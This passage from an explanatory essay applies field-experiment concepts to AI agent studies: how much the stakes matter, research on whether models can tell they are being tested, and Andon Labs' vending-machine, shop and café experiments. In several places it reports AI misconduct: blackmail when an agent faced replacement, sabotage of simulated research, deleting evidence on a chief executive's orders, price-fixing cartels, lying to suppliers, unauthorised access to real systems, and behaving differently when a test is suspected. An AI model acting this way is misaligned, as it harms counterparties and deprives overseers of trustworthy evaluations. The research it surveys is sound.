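| Counterparty | Gains nothing from a higher price | Keeps the higher price |
| Researcher | Resets the software after a mistake | May have to refund people or stop the study |

The counterparty's stakes affect the agent most directly. Suppose a seller could spend twenty minutes writing a misleading description that has a 10 percent chance of making the agent overpay by $200. With real money, the attempt is worth $20 on average, so some sellers will try it. With play money, sellers have no financial reason to try, so the agent may look hard to fool only because nobody has tried.

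Human experiments suggest how much stakes can change behavior. Cox and Sadiraj describe a game in which three players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game and take the largest share of a growing pot. When the most a player could win was $25.60, 2.6 percent of exits came at the first opportunity. When the maximum was $2,560, 72 percent of exits in the last fifteen rounds did. Stakes don't always matter this much. In a similar game, students playing for ten times the original payoffs behaved much like earlier students.

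Higher stakes can also make people more willing to accept a bad deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In one study that Cox and Sadiraj cite, people rejected fewer offers when the sums were very large. A volunteer with nothing to lose may turn down, out of irritation, a low offer from an agent that a seller who needs the money would accept. A study with play money could therefore make the agent's counterparties more honest and more stubborn than they would be with real money.

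Mistakes with real money are expensive for the principal and the researcher. If an agent pays twice for the same $500 card in a sandbox, the researcher records an error, but if the agent was spending a collector's savings, somebody also has to recover the money. The collector will then probably set a spending limit or insist on approving purchases. These precautions change the agent's scaffold and instructions, so the agent in the real-money study may differ from the one that performed well in the sandbox.

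### What natural stakes can mean

In a framed field experiment, as List defines it, naturally occurring stakes replace induced values. His formula assumes the subject receives the market payoff, π. A deployed agent has no income, so π has to stand for the principal's income, to the extent that the agent is instructed to pursue it.

The stakes in an agent study are natural if the principal and the counterparties gain and lose what they ordinarily would, and the agent has its usual information about those gains and losses. The agent doesn't need to want money. Its instructions should be the usual ones, so adding "this is real money" makes the study less natural if the deployed agent is never told this.

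Real money isn't enough to meet this definition. If the researcher refunds every loss, the principal has no reason to supervise the agent. If the budget is $5 when collectors normally spend $500, a dishonest seller has little reason to cheat. The principal may also have unusual aims. For example, an AI company that owns the shop its agent runs may learn more from an interesting failure than from a modest profit.

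A researcher can separate the agent's response to stakes from everyone else's. To measure the agent's response, the researcher keeps the trades real and changes only what the agent reads about the stakes. This works at least until the other parties notice a difference and react. The researcher can measure the effect of the people's own stakes by keeping the agent's instructions fixed and changing whether trades take effect, as long as the people involved know whether they do. In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded on people's behalf in some markets where trades took effect and others where they did not.

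## Whether the agent knows it is being studied

If a researcher tells the people in a trade about the study but not their agents, the agents may still not count as unaware. List's dealers on the show floor did not know about the experiment because nobody had told them and the buyers looked like any other buyers. An AI agent can judge only from the text in its input. If that text describes a company that doesn't exist, or a customer who writes like a researcher, the agent may recognise that it is being tested even though nobody told it.

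Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to believe, that it is being tested. Researchers study it by looking at four things.

| What researchers look at | How they observe it |
|---|---|
| Internal representation | The numbers inside the model differ between tests and ordinary use |
| Saying so | The model writes, in its reasoning or its answer, that this may be a test |
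| Acting on it | The model handles the same task differently when it recognises a test |
| Being told | The instructions state that the model is in a test, or that it is deployed |

With people, being told about a study and knowing about it usually go together, so a researcher can set A in List's model according to what the subjects were told. With agents, any of the four can occur without the others. For example, the numbers inside a card-buying agent's model might differ between an invented seller and a real one, even though the agent writes nothing about the difference and bargains the same way with both.

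### What models can tell when asked

The most direct way to find out whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript of an interaction and ask. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, such as people's coding sessions with an agent. A model read each transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

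Li and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models tested had AUROCs from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than the older ones from the same company.

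Whether a model classifies a transcript as a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 almost never classified transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but it nearly always did when they asked where the transcripts came from. Both answers are reasonable, because a benchmark can contain a genuine programming problem, so a single yes-or-no question can't settle whether a model "knows" it is in a test.

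The agent's style also affects the scores. Every model rated real sessions as more lifelike when Claude Opus 4.5 was the agent. The agent's model explained about 11 percent of the variation in scores for real transcripts. A researcher who compares tests of one model with real use of another may therefore be measuring a difference in writing style.

Asking a model about evaluation also puts that idea into its input. If this raises every score equally, AUROC stays the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues can't rule out that it raises some scores more than others, and they have to assume that the models answer honestly. They treat their results as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

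### Representing a test and mentioning it

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what happens inside six downloadable models with what those models write. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator. For each model, they averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions to get a probe, a direction along which they could score any new prompt. At each model's best layer, the probe separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7.

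However, the models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model to questions from the honesty test, and another model graded each response from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for a strategic change in behaviour. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses received a 0. The probe also poorly predicted which questions would lead to a mention. The correlation between the probe's scores and the grades stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

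The probe direction still somewhat influences what a model writes. Heidari and colleagues steered four models by pushing their internal activity towards the test side, and the average grade rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points in three of them.

It is less clear what such probes detect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found that the probes respond overwhelmingly to the typical layout of a benchmark question and do not carry over to free-form text. Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem by building their probe from matched pairs, but the two sets of prompts they tested it on still differed in topic, style and length.

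Models that classify transcripts can make the same mistake. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 downloadable models, and 24 recognised tests better than chance. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491, no better than guessing, when the layout no longer revealed the answer. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that is merely sensitive to features of tests from one that uses those features to pursue different aims in different settings. Both kinds of model can distort an experiment, but only the second resembles a person who behaves well because somebody is watching.

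How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the task. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so in fewer than 5 percent of cases under every condition. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated sensitive work at an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned before acting, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent.

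A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it were in a test with no sign of this in its written reasoning. A researcher who discards every run in which the agent mentions a test therefore can't assume that it was unaware in the rest.

### Telling a model that it is deployed

The obvious remedy is to tell the model that its work is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They generated 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher (technical vocabulary, long sentences, citations) and the other in the style of an ordinary user. They added a programming question and asked several models whether they were in an evaluation or in real use.

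Even when the instructions said the model was deployed, the probability that it answered "evaluation" ranged from 15 to 55 percent. The researcher's style raised the probability by 13 to 27 percentage points. In a separate comparison of three models, the versions that reason before answering suspected an evaluation 9 to 31 percentage points more often than the versions that don't.

Baek and colleagues interpret this as awareness that persists whatever the instructions say. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because the question offered "evaluation" as an answer and the models might never have raised it themselves. The assurance in this experiment was also false, so the models that doubted it were right. Such an assurance is weak evidence in any case, since a researcher running a test can write it as easily as a company can.

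A claim can also change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't believe it. *VirtualCrime* (2026) questioned models about simulated crimes and told some of them that a user was carrying out the plans in the real world. DeepSeek-R1 rated the strongest version of this claim as credible in 94.5 percent of runs, yet it never refused to answer, with or without the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never rated the claim as credible, but its refusal rate rose from 4.5 to 73.2 percent when the prompt combined the claim with a statement about responsibility. A researcher who checked only whether these two models believed the claim would have misjudged its effect on their refusals.

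Baek and colleagues also raise the possibility of a demand effect. In human experiments, this occurs when subjects guess what the researcher hopes to find and change their behaviour to provide it. A model trained to please its users might likewise produce the bad behaviour that safety researchers are plainly interested in, which would explain some of the misconduct in simulations.

To test this idea, Baek and colleagues studied responses in which a model behaved differently depending on whether it had been told its conversations were monitored. They ran these responses through a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, and recorded which of its internal features were active. Features related to how a response would be rated differed most between the monitored and unmonitored conditions, while features related to getting caught were highly active in both. But GPT-OSS-20B was reading text that another model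 had written, so its activity is weak evidence of why that model behaved as it did. The researchers conclude that current methods can't distinguish a wish to please from strategic deception.

Whichever explanation is right, the researcher can guard against demand effects by having ordinary customers write the requests, or at least by not writing them in a researcher's style.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

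The possibility that an agent knows it is being studied already affects how companies and outside evaluators assess models. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said it was in a test.

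An agent that knows it is being studied could behave better or worse. A model whose training rewarded good answers on tests may behave better when it recognises one, much as people put more weight on doing the right thing (List's ψ) when somebody is watching. It may also behave worse, for example by complying more readily with harmful requests, because there seem to be no real consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes both possibilities. List's model allows only for the first, since it assumes that awareness always adds weight to the moral payoff.

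The best-known evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested comes from Anthropic's 2025 research on agentic misalignment. In one simulation, an AI agent with access to a company's email learned that the company planned to replace it and found evidence of an employee's affair. The blogger thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said it was really deployed and 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test.

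This comparison is observational rather than experimental, because nobody randomly assigned runs to the two groups. Each run's group depended on what the model said, and whatever led it to say "this is real" may also have led it to blackmail. Comparing children who attended a preschool programme with children who didn't has the same problem when parents chose whether to enrol them.

A misleading gap can be large. Suppose the model reasons hastily in 100 runs and carefully in another 100. It resorts to blackmail in 60 percent of the hasty runs and none of the careful ones, regardless of what its output states about being in a test. Careful reasoning also makes the model more likely to detect that the company is invented.

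| | Says it is deployed | Says it is in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty runs | 90 | 10 |
| Careful runs | 10 | 90 |
| Blackmail among all 100 | 54 | 6 |

The gap in this example is almost the same as Anthropic's, even though the model's statements about its situation have no effect on its behavior. Anthropic's gap may still be partly causal, but to find out how much, a researcher would have to randomize what the model is told or made to state about its situation in each run.

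Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff reached a very different result in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (2026). According to Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they found that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes the result in the same way. It also cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models comply with requests when they think they are observed and when they don't. The gap exceeded 1 percent in only five models.

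The two results could both be true. The blackmail figures come from one model in an extreme scenario, while Knecht and colleagues' finding is about what reasoning models say. A model could also recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it, which would make the mentions look unimportant.

Later studies also found little connection between whether a model mentioned a test and how it acted. Kaplan gave a small Qwen model 100 examples of harmful medical advice before asking whether it would seek more resources or access for itself. It mentioned a test on 75 percent of the questions, compared with 39 percent after examples of correct advice, but its answers stayed about the same. In Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated research project in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and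 in four of the eight in which it didn't. Lynch and colleagues warn that such small groups are weak evidence either way. The runs also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups.

When researchers tell models about a test, they can control which models get which information. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models the same harmful requests with different statements attached.

| Statement added to the request | Average compliance |
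|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

The models became more cautious both when told about a grader and when told that the situation was real. The two conditions differed by only one percentage point, so the models may have been responding to any sign that the request was serious. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models less cautious, and raised one older Qwen model's compliance by 30 points. Most of the individual effects in the study were too small to distinguish from chance.

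The effect was even less consistent in a simulated purchasing task. According to *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), telling agents about an evaluation reduced one kind of authorisation error by 1.59 percentage points on average, but the median effect was zero and errors sometimes increased.

Another approach is to change the awareness inside the model. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified 5,000 neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested. When they held these neurons at their usual level of activity, the models almost stopped mentioning tests. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, which would suggest that awareness had been making it more cautious.

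However, QwQ-32B also refused less often in runs that never mentioned a test, and such mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also carry a signal for refusing. The apparent effect of awareness in earlier steering experiments may also have come from changing refusals directly.

These studies suggest that a model's remark about being tested usually has little influence on what it does next. What the researcher tells the model can matter more, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models. A company that uses one particular agent can therefore take little reassurance from an average effect near zero.

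The awareness wedge, ΔA, is how much awareness changes the effect of a treatment, so none of these figures measures it. If a sales agent makes fewer false statements when it suspects a test, but an instruction to check facts reduces them by the same amount whether or not it suspects one, ΔA is zero.

### Artificial environments that the agent is not told about

In List's four types of experiment, subjects in an artificial environment always know they are being studied. AI agents are routinely put in artificial environments without knowing this, but doing the same with people takes something like a staged accident with actors, which is rare in economics.

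| Environment | Subject told about the study | Subject not told |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed (E = 0) | Conventional laboratory and artefactual field experiments | Rare with people, routine with agents |
| Natural (E = 1) | Framed field experiments | Natural field experiments |

In a typical example, *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models that they were monitoring staff messages at SPEBank, a fictional company. In the scenario, an employee who had found evidence of fraud sent a message saying they were bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive told the agent to delete the employee's messages. GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs, while GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large deleted the messages in all ten of theirs. Nobody told the models that the company was fictional, though Rivasseau acknowledges that they may have recognised the test.

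A study of an agent is secret by default, and the researcher has to add a sentence to disclose it, whereas keeping a study secret from people takes work. The researcher can therefore easily vary the agent's awareness while keeping the environment fixed, which the four standard types don't allow in a constructed environment.

The complication is that an agent may suspect a test even if nobody mentions one. Suppose it does so in a share q of the runs in which it isn't told. If being told always makes it aware, and suspecting a test has the same effect as being told about one, then

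effect when told − effect when not told = (1 − q) × awareness wedge

In the example of the invented sales agent, the instruction to check facts might change the rate of false statements by −30 percentage points when the agent knows about the laboratory experiment and by −28 when it isn't told. The difference is then −2 points. The wedge is this difference divided by the share of the runs without telling in which the agent doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in 3 percent of those runs, the wedge is −2 ÷ 0.97, or about −2.1 points. If it suspects one in half of them, the wedge is −2 ÷ 0.5, or −4 points.

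The answer therefore depends on how the researcher measures suspicion. Counting mentions of it often gives a few percent, while asking the model directly can give a much higher figure. The formula also assumes that runs with and without suspicion are otherwise alike, which was not true of the hasty and careful runs in the blackmail example.

### Can a realistic sandbox replace a natural field experiment?

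The risks of experimenting in a live market might seem unnecessary if an agent can't distinguish a sandbox from ordinary use. Souly and colleagues came close to building such a sandbox for routine programming. They logged their own institute's use of the coding agent Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and reran them in a simulation in which another model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands. They showed models a real and a simulated transcript side by side and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model chose correctly 62 percent of the time, and most did worse than chance.

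Models recognised the same simulation as a test far more often when the task gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and they frequently said that the situation was unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness that comes from the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from awareness that comes from the task. Better software can reduce the first kind but can't do much about the second, because companies rarely give agents such tasks in ordinary use.

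Another way to make a test realistic is to begin with real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), OpenAI researchers took past conversations with an older model, removed its reply, and had a new model write one instead. OpenAI uses these replies to forecast the new model's behaviour, and can check the forecast against real traffic after release. Outsiders can't see those private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* whether public ones could serve the same purpose.

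Replaying conversations works best for a single reply. The recorded customer can't respond to the new message, so an agent that negotiates over many steps would soon need a simulated one. The earlier messages also keep the older model's style. Li and colleagues found that style still affected how real a transcript looked after they replaced its last nine messages.

A convincing sandbox removes only the error that comes from the agent's awareness of being studied. With the original figures for the sales agent, hiding the study perfectly would have removed 4 of the 24 points of error. A simulated customer who is too patient will distort the result even if the agent is certain that the customer is real.

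A sandbox can still substitute for a natural field experiment when the other differences between the two are small, as they may be for programming work that involves no customers or rivals.

### Does a live setting guarantee that the agent is unaware?

A model can mistake ordinary use for a test, so running a study on a live platform doesn't guarantee that the agent thinks its task is real. Li and colleagues asked six models about genuine coding sessions, and on average the models classified a session as an evaluation in about half of their answers. The average was 41 percent for sessions in which Claude Opus had been the agent and 60 percent for those with Gemini. The questions may have prompted some of these answers, so the figures probably overstate how often agents suspect a test when nobody asks them about it.

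A live study can also contain clues that it is a study. Suppose a researcher runs a card-buying agent on a real marketplace but writes its instructions in careful academic prose, or exposes it to an improbable series of dishonest sellers. Even if every seller and card is real, the agent may conclude that somebody is testing it.

Sometimes a researcher intends a test but the setting is live. In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which the models might have had internet access. An agent told to attack a practice target has reason to assume that whatever it finds is part of the exercise, so recognising the test could make real harm more likely.

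If agents sometimes suspect a test during ordinary work, a study in which they never do does not perfectly match that work. Souly and colleagues argue similarly that if the same sensitive tasks occur in tests and in deployment, they will probably raise the same suspicion in both, so the test remains informative. List's reference effect assumes that subjects are entirely unaware of being studied, which is reasonable for card dealers at their own tables. For an agent, a better standard is that it should suspect a test no more often in the study than in its ordinary work.

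A company can check whether a study makes its sales agent suspect a test by comparing how often the agent mentions one in the study's logs and in its ordinary logs. If the rate is 2 percent in ordinary conversations and 3 percent in the study, awareness is unlikely to explain much of the result. If the rate in the study is 30 percent, something in the set-up is revealing the test, even if every customer is real. Because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it, the company should also show the model a sample of both kinds of transcript and ask which came from an evaluation.

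## One task at several points on the spectrum: AI agents running shops

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has given agents roughly the same task in a simulation, in company offices, and in shops open to the public. The agent chooses what to stock, finds suppliers, sets prices and tries to make a profit. Agents earned thousands of dollars in the simulation but lost money in the first shops with human customers. Other things changed along with the setting, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the setting alone.

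### A simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, and pays $2 a day for the location. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some simulated suppliers overcharge, change the terms of a deal or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told that only its final bank balance will count.

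The best scores roughly doubled in 2026.

| Reported | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

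The Gemini figure comes from Inc., and the last three from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs usually averages five runs, and used six for those three models. With so few runs, small differences mean little. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives margins of error of $2,094 for one and $1,181 for the other. According to the research group Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score, which GPT-6 Astra achieved.

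In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes a round in July in which the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000, although Opus 5 scored higher when running alone. In four games in September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930.

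### Price-fixing and false claims

Agents in the Arena often agreed to keep prices high. In February, Opus 4.6 organised an agreement that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and months later denied doing so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 also formed cartels and deceived others. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, but it had dropped the other misconduct and earned less.

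The pattern then returned with Claude Fable 5, which Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes as the only model to propose price-fixing in its games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. These agreements didn't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

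False claims to suppliers have been more persistent. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5, for example, asked its soda supplier for a price of $1.00 and failed to get it. It was paying $1.35 when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had not paid for.

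Lying worked in the soda example, but GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. It is also hard to know how the misconduct would change in a real market, because the instructions make profit the only goal and no real supplier loses anything, which at least some of the agents seem to have realised.

Radio Royal quotes Andon Labs' researchers as saying that Opus 4.6 had probably worked out that it was in a simulation, which they offered as a partial explanation for its ruthlessness. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark by name. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the model recalled from the published paper that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions.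 It placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and ranked 12th.

One model was ruthless and made a lot of money, while the other was timid and made less. Observers attributed both results to the agent's suspicion, but nobody randomly assigned that suspicion, so neither explanation is secure. Fable 5.2's memory of the paper is a separate problem, because the paper describes how customer demand works, and no shopkeeper can read such a description before opening.

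### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the task into the real world in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The goods, customers and web search tool were real, but Andon Labs' staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not send real emails. They also restocked the shelves.

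Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but it only said it would keep the request in mind. It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. Its worst loss followed a craze for tungsten cubes, a novelty item it bought in quantity and sold below cost. For two days it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

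By August 2025 the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in total sales to over 500 users, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. In another case, somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs required a person to approve purchases, so no order went through.

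Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that went much better, with weekly losses largely eliminated. The researchers replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, rewrote the instructions, and added a web browser, customer records and a list of what each item had cost. They also opened machines in New York and London.

In Anthropic's view, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but they were more realistic.

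A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite this agent.

The customers changed too. Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, though some found other tricks. One got the agents to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, but they backed out when a colleague pointed out that US law bans such contracts.

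The staff were losing interest in breaking the system, so Anthropic put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and let reporters test the set-ups from both phases. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its whole stock, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the machine went bankrupt. According to *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

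The office business has since become routine. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, as doubting that humans could do much better after the first year. His company built the agents, and his opinion would be more persuasive alongside the financial accounts of a similar machine run by a person.

### A shop and a café open to the public

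Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave a corporate card and $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna sets the prices and chooses the stock, which includes board games, books, candles and a few snacks. It also hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

By September the balance had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. A reporter who came on a sunny weekday afternoon found no other customers. Felix, one of the workers, said the job was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist.

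Luna's authority may be more limited than a human manager's. In August it decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out.

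The Stockholm café also opened in April 2026, run by a Gemini-based agent called Mona with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000. Mona had arranged the electricity, the internet connection and a permit for outdoor seating. It had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

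Andon Labs attributed some of the early loss to set-up costs, but business was still poor in the autumn. As of November 12, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

In the newest live test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 on November 30 and had its own bank account, card and website. No person was allowed to help.

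| Model | Total sales, five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least. Few new businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours, whoever runs them, so the ranking mostly reflects how much each model spent. The ranking could easily change over a simulated year.

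### Classifying the studies

Most of these studies assign no treatment. Project Vend, the shop and the café are open-world evaluations, in which researchers closely study an agent on one or a few long, real-world tasks and judge it mainly by reading its logs. Andon Market has no second shop to compare it with, although Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes it as a "controlled experiment". We can still classify each study by its features, starting with the agents.

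| Study | Subject | Environment | Stakes | Awareness | Closest type for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | Many models in a scaffold built for the test | Constructed | A simulated balance | Instructions describe a job, but some models recognised a test | Conventional laboratory experiment |
| Project Vend, phase one | One Claude system built for the project | Real goods and customers, staff posing as the wholesaler | The project's money | Published instructions describe a business | Framed field experiment |
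| Project Vend, phase two | The same system with new models and tools | Mostly natural, with human approval of purchases | The project's money | Not established | Between framed and natural |
| Newsroom machine | The systems from both phases | A real office with customers trying to break the agent | A small real budget | Not established | Framed field experiment |
| Andon Market | One Claude system | A real shop | $100,000 | Knows that the public is judging it | Framed field experiment |
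| Stockholm café | One Gemini system | A real café | $21,000 | Not established | Between framed and natural |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Three models on one platform | Real websites and payments | $1,000 per business | Not established | Between framed and natural |

The entry for Andon Market may be surprising, since nothing about the shop is simulated, including its customers and money. But its agent, Luna, knows it is being studied, because Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, answers critics who think the shop proves only that people find AI interesting.

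Most of the agents are also unusual subjects, because Andon Labs built them for research. A company that buys a shopkeeping agent next year may get one with a different scaffold. This matters less for the online businesses, which ran on Pion, a platform Andon Labs is opening to other companies.

The customers need a separate table.

| Study | Subjects | Environment | Stakes | Awareness | Closest type for the customers |
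|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | None, since the customers are simulated | | | | None |
| Project Vend | Mostly staff of an AI company | Their own office | Small purchases, and the fun of fooling the agent | Yes | Framed, but with a convenient pool |
| Newsroom machine | Journalists | Their own office | Free goods and a good story | Yes | Framed, but with a convenient pool |
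| Andon Market | Members of the public | A real shop | Their own money | Many know | Between framed and natural |
| Stockholm café | Members of the public | A real café | Their own money | Some probably know | Between framed and natural |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Online shoppers | Real websites | Their own money | Not established | Natural, if nobody told them |

Andon Market advertises itself as San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and lists the newspapers and television stations that have covered it. This publicity affects both who comes in and what they know. According to Luna's post, some customers visit out of curiosity about the AI. In List's terms, the shop has a participation wedge for its customers, even though they were not asked to sign a consent form.

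### Andon Labs' explanation

In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said that the real world is more complex, but that the biggest reason for the early results was that human customers could interact with the agent, which "created all of these strange scenarios". In the original version of Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218, while a person doing the same task finished with $844. In the office, Claudius lost money on the discounts and tungsten cubes that people asked for.

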